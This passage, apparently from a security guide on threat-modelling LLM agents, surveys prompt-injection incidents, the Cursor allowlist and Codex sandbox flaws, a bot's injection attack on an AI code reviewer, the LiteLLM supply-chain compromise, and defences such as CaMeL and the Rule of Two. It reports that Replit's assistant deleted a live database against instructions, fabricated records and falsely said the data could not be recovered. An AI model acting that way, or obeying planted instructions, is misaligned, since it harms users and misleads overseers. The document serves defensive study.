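Many of these authors are defending their own websites against AI systems that collect their text. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine were only requests for the model's system prompt. Another 48 instances, listed in the table as promotion, were attempts to get a job candidate approved, so the hiring company's problem already exists on a small scale.

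Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models followed the injected instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest rate was 8 per cent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure, which seems to help a model identify text from, say, a comment or a hidden field. A developer who strips web pages down to plain text to save money may also remove some protection.

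We can learn little about attacks like EchoLeak from these low numbers. The researchers searched the public web, which doesn't include private mailboxes, for 3,963 known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. The EchoLeak email succeeded partly because it avoided that kind of wording. So the study mainly counts crude attempts on public web pages, and the compliance rates come from similar texts.

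Google searched a similar archive of two to three billion pages a month and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or requests to leave a site alone. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. Malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no totals, so the increase may be a small number of pages.

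Some attackers want money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes web pages found by the security company Forcepoint. One page contained complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, written for AI agents that can make payments. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling.

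Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 24 attempts on one page to persuade an AI reviewer to approve a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The team knows of no confirmed case of this working on an ad-checking system in use.

The clearest attempt at theft came to light in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site pretended to offer a software library and told visiting agents to pay a licence fee, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The fee was only a few dollars, and Zscaler suspects the amount was chosen to stay under agents' spending limits.

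Zscaler gave 26 models a browser and a payment tool in a closed test environment, and four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The website and the attacker's wallet were real. The wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount that the site requested, so the only confirmed victims were the test agents.

Much of the other evidence from 2026 still comes from demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days in July. In one attack, a browser extension faked a user's click and made Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's mail and documents. The attack needed no hidden instructions, because Claude's extension never checked whether the click was real.

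Official vulnerability entries don't help much with counting either. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory from May, has the same title as the one for EchoLeak. The title gives the result, a possible information leak, but not the cause, so counting such entries would not show how many involved prompt injection.

A team can fairly record that attackers are trying indirect prompt injection and that most of the attempts found so far are crude. It would have less reason to conclude that a successful attack is unlikely, because an employee hit by EchoLeak would have noticed almost nothing, and a company can't report a theft it never learns of. The hiring company could at least compare the text in each CV file with what a person sees on the page, and count the applicants who have hidden text. That count would still miss a CV whose instructions are visible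 and read like an ordinary covering letter.

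## Coding agents: when the model can run commands

The hiring assistant has a few tools, so a team can consider the worst use of each. A coding agent usually has a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The model can use the shell to start any program on the computer, so listing its tools no longer gives a team much idea of what it can do.

Suppose the hiring company's engineers use such an agent to maintain the assistant. When an engineer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the code in the repository (the shared store of the company's code and its history), edits files, installs packages and runs the tests. It works under the engineer's account, so it can use any passwords and access keys on that machine, perhaps including the key to the CV database. It also reads text written by strangers, such as bug reports, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection just as email exposed Copilot. The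 agent can also change code that will run later, including the few lines in the repository that keep Leeds recruiters out of Bristol's records.

A jailbreak by the engineer matters much less. An engineer who jailbreaks the agent to delete files could have typed the command directly, so Microsoft's reassurance about Skeleton Key holds almost completely. It no longer holds if the company connects the same agent to a chat channel where any employee can give it tasks, because every employee can then use the engineer's access through the agent.

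### Cursor's allowlist

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Approving each command by hand is tedious, so Cursor offers an automatic mode with an allowlist. Commands on the list run immediately, and the user has to approve everything else.

Some commands ran without approval although they were not on the list, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. These were built-ins, commands that are part of the shell itself. Some of them change environment variables, settings that other programs read when they start. An attacker who got instructions into the prompt could use a built-in to change how a trusted program behaved when the agent later ran it.

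The allowlist checked which command the agent was running but not the settings it would run under. Asking a person to approve the command would not have helped much, because it would have looked familiar and harmless. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how the security company Pillar found the flaw, and reports that the attack worked even when the allowlist was empty. Some versions of the attack never triggered a request for approval.

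Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026. The editor now asks the user about any command it cannot classify. Cursor also began to discourage allowlists and describes its own as best-effort and "not a security guarantee".

Lisichkin would go further, dropping allowlists altogether and letting agents run any command inside an isolated environment. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, said that allowlists had made some attacks easier by approving the commands in advance, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Fogel also works for Pillar, so this is not independent support. The Cursor case does show that an allowlist is weak when it includes general-purpose programs that can run other code. An attack on an AI code reviewer a month later showed that a short list of narrow commands is different.

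### A code reviewer that strangers could start

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking open-source projects. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counted at least seven target repositories. Most of the attacks exploited ordinary weaknesses in the projects' automated workflows, but one targeted a model.

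The project ambient-code had set up Claude to review code that outsiders proposed. The bot proposed a change that replaced the project's instruction file for Claude with instructions to alter the repository and post a comment approving the change. The workflow was badly configured because any GitHub user could start a review, which ran with write access to the repository and loaded the instruction file from the proposer's copy.

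Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted instructions and refused to follow them. The bot tried again with a subtler version, which also failed. The workflow also had a second defence that did not depend on the model, because it allowed only four commands, for reading proposed changes, listing issues and posting comments. If the attack had fooled Claude, Claude could have posted the fake approval, and a careless maintainer might have believed it, but Claude could not have changed the code.

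Two refusals are thin evidence about what would happen on the hundredth attempt, whereas the four-command limit would still apply then.

### Codex and its sandbox

Isolation, which Lisichkin prefers to allowlists, can also fail. Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. Its sandbox, a restricted environment for the agent's commands, was supposed to let the agent write files only inside the folder where the user had started the session.

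In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, a bug let the model choose that folder. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, Codex could treat a working directory generated by the model as the sandbox's boundary. If the model named a folder elsewhere on the computer, the agent could write there and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10, while the Cursor flaw was rated 7.2.

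The hiring company would make the same mistake if its search tool took the recruiter's name from a field that the model fills in. The sandbox may have enforced its boundary correctly, but the model could change that boundary. Version 0.39.0 sets the boundary based on where the user started the session and ignores any boundary the model supplies.

The sandbox also blocked network access, and the bug did not affect that block. A fooled agent could damage files, or plant one that the user's other software might run later, but it could not send files directly to an attacker. A threat model should list the file and network limits separately, because one can fail without the other.

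A model could also have triggered the bug without an attacker, because picking the wrong folder by mistake would have moved the boundary in the same way.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Hostile code can also reach an application inside a package, which is code by others that developers download and build on. The LiteLLM package lets an application use many companies' models through one interface, and several popular frameworks for building agents depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that code in these versions collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

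The attackers apparently got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a free scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities, and Trivy's owner describes its part of the story in Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Together the two companies' accounts give this sequence:

1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository and took a privileged access token.
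2. Trivy's team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some.
3. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy. It stole credentials and also ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.
4. LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised Trivy, which could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.
5. On 24 March the attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process.

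In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give LiteLLM's own explanation of what went wrong: every build step shared one environment, which held the publishing credentials as fixed values, and the build did not pin Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, to a known version. A scanner needs permission to read a company's code, but not to publish it. LiteLLM has since started moving to separate environments and to short-lived credentials, which limit how long a thief can use them.

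Sources disagree about how long the packages were online and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM says they were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The figure of 47,000 in some press reports comes from Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, according to Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026). PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it runs the index and removed the packages. However, download counts may overstate how many users were affected, since an automated build may download the same package many times a day. A company checking whether it was affected should use the longest window given, which comes from LiteLLM's advice to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

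Many of the people affected had not chosen to upgrade. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed. People using LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with fixed versions of everything in it, were not affected.

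PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package so that the installer rejects anything different. A version label alone may not be enough. In Trivy's case, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version labels on one component to malicious code, so projects that asked for an old, trusted version received malware.

PyPI also recommends a waiting period, such as having the installer refuse packages less than three days old. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) suggests seven days. Either delay would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM release, which was removed the same day. But urgent security fixes need an exception, and waiting helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. Postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an email service, had fifteen clean versions before its publisher added a line that leaked data.

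These settings apply whether a person or an agent installs a package, but they matter more with an agent because it may add one in the middle of a task while nobody is watching. However, the installer also accepts an override on the command line, so an agent that can run any command can skip the waiting period, much as Codex could move its own boundary.

### What hackerbot-claw did and did not do

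Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives a more dramatic account. In this version, hackerbot-claw acted without human direction when it stole the publishing token and released the LiteLLM packages, which contained the bot itself.

The first-hand reports do not support this. LiteLLM and PyPI both describe a program for stealing credentials. The malware in Trivy contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua notes that the name could be a false flag but finds the attribution plausible because the methods match the group's earlier work. In July, the FBI named TeamPCP as responsible for both the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks.

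It is less clear who took Trivy's token in February. On 1 March Sharma attributed the theft to the bot, which had attacked Trivy and left a message in its repository. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* then traced an attack on Trivy about five hours before the bot's campaign to another account, and concluded that this earlier attack had probably obtained the token. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a record kept by a researcher at the security company Wiz, marks the claim that the bot compromised Trivy as false. It quotes Aqua's finding that the bot's behaviour differed from the other events.

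That may be too firm. A Trivy maintainer quoted by BoostSecurity thought the same attacker was probably behind both accounts, and the FBI's list of TeamPCP's servers includes one that Sharma linked to the bot. The bot did attack Trivy, and its owner may also have controlled the account that took the token, but none of these reports shows that the bot published LiteLLM.

The confusion makes a fairly conventional theft of credentials look like an AI attack, though the attackers did not have to fool a language model to compromise LiteLLM. A developer who classified the incident as prompt injection would look for the wrong fix. The useful step was to keep the publishing token away from the scanner.

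### OWASP's figures for 2026

The Help Net Security article mainly summarises the *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, which OWASP published in June 2026. The previous year's edition listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites real vulnerabilities and breaches for nearly every category.

Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents. The projects with the most published security advisories were n8n with 57, Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. Almost half of these 118 advisories are for n8n, a workflow automation platform, and only 33 are for the two coding agents, Claude Code and Roo-Code, so the counts don't support Help Net Security's interpretation that coding agents dominate. Advisory counts are also a poor way to choose a product, because a company that looks hard for flaws and publishes them all will seem worse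 than one that does neither.

OWASP also found that prompt injection contributes to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agentic applications. If a team fills in its threat model category by category and relies on the model to ignore planted instructions in all six, it has listed the same defence six times, and that defence will fail in all six categories at once.

Reviews go out of date quickly because these projects release so often. Seven of them released a new version at least once a day, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. A team that waits three days before installing anything would be about nine versions behind that project. That delay is acceptable for new features, but the team needs a way to hear about security fixes sooner.

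### Excessive agency

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" when a model has more power to act than its job requires, so that a wrong or manipulated output can do damage. OWASP attributes this to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

An agent has too many functions if it can take kinds of actions its task does not require. Cursor's agent could change environment variables that affected other programs, although no user had allowlisted those commands. A general-purpose shell almost guarantees this problem because nobody knows everything a shell can do.

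An agent has too many permissions when a function it needs can do more than it should. The ambient-code reviewer had to read the repository, but its workflow could also write to it. Trivy's access to LiteLLM's publishing credentials was the same fault in a system with no language model.

The best example of too much autonomy is a 2025 accident at Replit, a company whose coding assistant builds software from users' descriptions. The assistant deleted a production database, the live database a business depends on, and nothing required it to wait for a person to confirm.

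It helps to separate the causes because each suggests a different fix. At Replit, a confirmation step might have stopped the deletion. So might an account that could read the live data but not delete it, and that restriction would have kept working after the user grew tired of confirmations. People tire of approval prompts quickly, and developers put common commands on Cursor's allowlist to avoid the prompts.

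### When nobody is attacking

Replit's assistant deleted a database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also created thousands of fictional records and wrongly reported that nobody could reverse the deletion. Help Net Security recounts the case from OWASP's report, which stresses that there was no attacker.

Like the hiring assistant's instruction to search only one office's records, this was only text in a prompt, which a model can disregard without a jailbreak. A threat model that lists only attackers omits this risk.

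OWASP argues that companies should stop giving AI safety and AI security to separate teams, because an accident and an attack exploit the same permissions. The argument holds for limits on what an agent can do, since a read-only account protects the data from both. But some defences work only against an attacker. At Replit, a filter that looks for planted instructions would have found none, and abuse monitoring would have found no abuse, because the customer was honest. Clearer instructions may make accidents rarer but will not deter anyone who wants to steal the data.

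Companies should not count on such accidents being rare. Suppose ten engineers each give an agent 20 tasks a day for 220 working days, or 44,000 tasks a year. At a hypothetical rate of one destructive mistake per 20,000 tasks, the company can expect about two a year. A team is unlikely to know its actual rate, so it makes more sense to start with the worst thing the agent could do under its current permissions.

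For the hiring company's coding agent, the entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the hiring company writes |
| --- | --- |
| What can go wrong | While fixing a bug, the agent deletes or alters live applicant records |
| Who causes it | Nobody. An engineer makes an ordinary request |
| Why it is possible | The engineer's machine holds a key that can write to the live database |
| What the company will do | Remove that key, and give the agent a test database of invented applicants |
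| How the company will notice | The database keeps its own log, which the agent cannot edit |
| How the company will recover | Daily backups under a separate account, with a practice restoration every quarter |
| Residual risk | The agent writes a faulty change, an engineer approves it, and it damages records after release |

The false report at Replit is why the log and the backups have to be outside the agent's reach. A customer who believed it might have given up on data that was still recoverable. After an accident, the engineer should check the database's log to see what happened and try to restore the data, whatever the agent reports.

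## Designs that limit what a fooled model can do

A read-only database account limits what a coding agent can damage. Four proposals from 2025 apply the same idea to the path that text takes through an application. They all assume that a model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, so they put the limits in ordinary code, which text in a prompt can't change.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) comes from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of splitting the work between a model that plans and a model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. Suppose a recruiter asks the hiring assistant to invite an applicant called Dana Reyes to interview on Thursday.

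1. The privileged model receives the recruiter's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no CVs. It writes a plan as a short program: fetch Reyes's CV, find the email address in it, and send the invitation there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the CV. The privileged model never sees it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the CV and returns the email address.
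4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that the developer wrote. The function looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If Reyes has hidden an instruction in the CV to email every other applicant's file to a private address, the quarantined model may well follow it. But that model can only return a value, and the interpreter expects an email address, so at worst the invitation goes to the wrong place. The CV can't add a step to the plan, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

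The policies guard against attacks that corrupt a value in the plan without changing the plan itself. Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to send the shortlist to the manager whose address is in an email thread, and an outsider has added a message with a false address to the thread. The plan is correct, but the shortlist goes to the outsider. A policy can block sending applicants' data to any address that came from an incoming message, but it will also block the manager's real address when that comes from the thread.

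An agent that refuses in this way completes fewer ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) gives results for AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted injections. Attacks on one agent succeeded 28.3 per cent of the time without a defence and 0.4 per cent with CaMeL. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 87.0 per cent of its tasks without CaMeL and 40.4 per cent with it. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks got past CaMeL, but the agent using it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

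Both papers propose rival defences, so their authors had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues reported more favourable results for an extension of CaMeL. Across five models, they found that the loss of usefulness shrank as the models got stronger, and was modest for the strongest. One of the team also helped to write the original CaMeL paper, so developers would do well to measure the loss on their own tasks.

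Turning off CaMeL's policies to recover some usefulness is risky. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without them on one model, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but lost most of its usefulness.

The same reruns exposed a case that the separation can't handle. In one task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two trials without policies, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. The user had handed control to whoever wrote the file, and CaMeL's threat model excludes such requests.

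CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies, and planted an instruction in its database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

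The proposed solution is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with separate channels. Attacks through the gap between agents therefore rarely succeeded in testing, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

A policy also checks only one tool call at a time. The hiring company might want a rule about the order of steps, for example that nobody receives a rejection until a recruiter has read their CV. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan against such rules before the interpreter runs any of it.

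CaMeL protects much less against the recruiter. It trusts the user's request, so a recruiter who jailbreaks the privileged model can make it write a plan that the system prompt forbids. CaMeL still applies its policies before every tool call. If one of them checks the recruiter's login, it will block a request for Bristol's records from someone in Leeds, even if the plan includes that request.

### Six patterns for narrower applications

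CaMeL is meant for agents that take on all sorts of tasks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that such general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for one application and restricting them. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to arrange this:

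- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might be able to link to a customer's last order or open the password page, and nothing else.
- **Plan then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, a planted calendar entry can change the wording of the email but not add another action.
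- **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each document alone and returns something simple, such as yes or no. Code or another model then combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM.** One model has the tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools.
- **Code then execute.** The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation.** The application removes text from the prompt once the model no longer needs it. For instance, it can turn a customer's message into a database query and delete the message before the model writes its answer.

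A fixed plan alone would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left through the answer the employee had asked for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a restricted agent's output must not carry data out through links, but a developer who copies only the diagram of the pattern could miss this.

CV screening is one of their ten worked cases, and it suits the hiring company. In the simplest design, the application pastes all the CVs into one prompt and asks for a ranking. An applicant can then hide a sentence that praises their own CV, or one that tells the model to ignore everybody who worked for a certain firm. Map-reduce prevents the second trick. For 200 applicants, it could work like this:

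1. The recruiter chooses the criteria before the application opens any CV. A model can suggest some from the job advertisement.
2. For each CV, the application starts a fresh model that sees only that CV and a form. The form asks for years of similar work (a number from 0 to 50), whether the applicant has the required licence (yes or no), and their highest qualification (one of five options).
3. Code rejects any answer that does not fit the form.
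4. Code calculates the score, with 10 points for each year of similar work up to five, 20 for the licence and up to 30 for the qualification.
5. The recruiter receives the ten highest scores along with the original CVs.

A hostile CV can get at most 100 points, which an applicant could also get by lying. It can't lower anyone else's score, because the model that reads it is given no other CV, and the number between 0 and 50 that the model passes on can't contain an instruction to the next stage.

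An applicant who hides an instruction only to raise their own score can still succeed, but the recruiter can now see that the applicant supposedly has five years of similar work and check the CV for it.

The company pays for 200 short model calls, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a model could rank more than a few dozen CVs in one prompt anyway. The form is a bigger drawback. Someone who learned the job by running a family business may score badly because no box fits that experience. If the company adds a free-text box for such cases and passes the text to another model, planted instructions can get through again. Showing the free text only to the recruiter is safer.

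Two of the six patterns also help when the user is the attacker. Action selection limits a jailbroken chatbot to a menu, so DPD's chatbot couldn't have written a poem about the company if it could only choose links. Context minimisation would have helped the Chevrolet dealer, because Fraser's story about being a manager would have been gone from the prompt by the time the model wrote the price of the Trax. Context minimisation offers less protection if the user can influence the search itself. In another of the worked cases, a chatbot shows passages from medicine leaflets, and a user may persuade the model to leave out the warnings.

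### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for choosing between designs. It concerns three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve what the agent does, or the developer has to find another reliable check. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to agents that change something, such as a booking or a file, without sending data out.

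Meta's example is an email assistant. With all three properties, a spam message could tell it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. The developer can remove any one of them:

| Properties kept | What the assistant does | What the user gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders and can send replies | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
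| A and C | Works in a test environment with no private data | Nearly everything an email assistant is for |
| A and B | Reads all mail, but sends only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a reason to distrust the exception for trusted recipients, though most users would want the last version. A planted instruction could make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive request or ignore an alert. No data would leave the company, and the colleague would trust the apparent sender. Requiring approval for internal mail too would be safer, at least when the assistant has read something from outside.

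An agent's properties can change during a session if the developer orders the changes carefully. For example, the agent can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate, and only then gain access to internal systems. It must not regain the ability to communicate in the same session, because a page it read earlier may still be in the prompt.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

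Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. For example, an agent might read web pages and pay small fees from a wallet. A developer who thinks B means only private data would count two properties and let it run. By Ayzenberg's definition, the wallet is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three. Ariel Fogel said that some attacks had worked with only two properties. Some of those may be cases like this one, though Infosecurity Magazine does not name the research.

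Meta's Rule of Two doesn't protect every application. A CV screener that only shows scores to a recruiter complies with the rule, because it processes untrusted input (A) and has access to private data (B) but can't change state or communicate externally (C). A hidden instruction in a CV can still raise its score. Meta acknowledges that the rule leaves out lower-consequence results such as misinformation in an answer, but for a screener a wrong answer is the main harm.

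The rule's effect on a user's own jailbreak depends on whether the team treats the user's messages as untrustworthy input (A). Meta's account of A is mostly about text from unknown outsiders, but a company running a public chatbot should treat its customers' messages as untrustworthy too.

### Dropping the model's privileges

David C took from Willison and Bista's exchange the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This is easy to apply to a single CV, but most prompts mix text from several people. The natural extension is that the model may then do only what every one of them is allowed to do. For example, a Leeds recruiter may search Leeds's records and send invitations, while an applicant may submit or withdraw their own application. The two have no permissions in common, so an assistant with a recruiter's question and an applicant's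 CV in the same prompt may write text but not call any tools.

If ordinary code enforces this, a fooled model can do only what the person who fooled it could already do. A Leeds recruiter who jailbreaks the assistant gets only Leeds's records, and an applicant who fools it gets nothing. The rule therefore enforces the condition that Microsoft's reassurance about Skeleton Key depended on.

An office assistant that followed the rule strictly would lose access to its tools as soon as it read an email from outside. A developer would have to combine the rule with one of the six patterns, so that a model with no privileges reads the email and passes a date or an amount to a model that still has its tools.

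The rule is hard to enforce for two reasons. First, the application has to know who wrote each text, and a colleague's email may contain a paragraph forwarded from a stranger. Second, if the assistant opens a confidential file and then reads the stranger's email, it is too late to withdraw its access to files, because the contents are already in the prompt. The application has to block every route out of the session or start a new session without the file. As with the Rule of Two, the text that the model writes can still be wrong.

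### Approval by habit

When a task doesn't fit these limits, developers often ask a person to approve each action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this where practical, but warn that tired people approve unsafe actions.

The best figures on human approval come from Anthropic, which was replacing approvals in its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the agent's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

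The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real engineer. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, a live database needs more protection than a control that catches one dangerous command in seven, and fewer late in the day.

Some users stop checking what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed everything in advance, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a real decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

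Better approval prompts help reviewers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

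| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

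Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final improvement, from the log to the consequence, could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, though they saw only a dozen requests and had good reason to be suspicious.

Asking users to write their own rules may be worse than asking them to approve each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who judged actions one at a time approved 40.3 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. In the study's first randomised sample, people who had written policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who judged each action. A product also shouldn't learn its rules from users' approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may come from fatigue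 or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Anthropic's replacement, an automated check, blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, more than the testers did. However, it is a filter rather than a limit in ordinary code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Its data also suggest that people's attention is better used on reviewing plans than individual prompts. Users who reject 3 per cent of individual prompts reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents. The hiring company could let its assistant search and sort CVs without asking, then show the recruiter one list of the week's invitations, with each recipient, the full text and the CV it is based on. The user's approval does not protect against a jailbreak, because the recruiter who wants the forbidden action is the one who clicks "allow", so a second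 person has to approve the action.

### Which attacker each design stops

| Design | The user's own jailbreak | Text from a third party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | Only the policies help | Protects the plan, and the policies protect the values |
| Action selector | Limits the user to the actions on the list | Results never reach the model |
| Context minimisation | Helps once the user's message is gone | Helps with text that the user pasted in, but not with search results |
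| The other four patterns | Little help | Limit what planted text can trigger |
| Rule of Two | Helps if the team counts the user as untrustworthy | Prevents the worst results, but not false answers |
| Privilege drop | Limits the model to the user's own access | Limits the model to the writer's access |
| Human approval | Helps only if someone else approves | Helps if the reviewer notices |

A team worried about Skeleton Key should therefore start with the user's permissions. A database check keeps a Leeds recruiter out of the Bristol records with almost no effort, whereas CaMeL would take a lot.

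### Who uses these designs

The Agent Control Standard, a shared standard for some of the mechanisms that support these designs, appeared on 27 May 2026 as version 0.1.0. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that the standard's creators had donated it to the project. According to the project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the standard defines the points at which an agent platform lets outside code inspect the agent's behaviour, and how safety policies can act at those points while the agent runs. The launch announcement on Business Wire argues that governance frameworks agree that such controls are needed but don't specify how to build them.

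The standard gives a developer somewhere to put a rule, such as one that removes the email tool after the agent has read a CV, but the company still has to write the rule. There is little evidence of use so far. Fogel (2026) describes how Pillar is adopting the standard in its own platform, but Pillar employs Fogel and is a founding contributor to the standard.

Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a buyer should ask which one a product supports. Microsoft's specification defines eight points for checks, from the agent's start to its shutdown, including one before each tool call. In Microsoft's example, a policy stops an email agent from writing to anyone outside the company. The policy can also use labels on data, much as CaMeL does, but the application has to track what the agent has read and report it. If the application doesn't report a confidential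 file, the policy can't take it into account. CrewAI, which makes an agent framework, supports the specification.

The other designs have spread mainly as advice. David C's post points developers to both CaMeL and the six patterns, and McKerchar uses the Rule of Two in guidance for the security company Sophos. Much of the published work on CaMeL comes from researchers who are extending it or competing with it, so it is weak evidence of how many companies run something similar privately.

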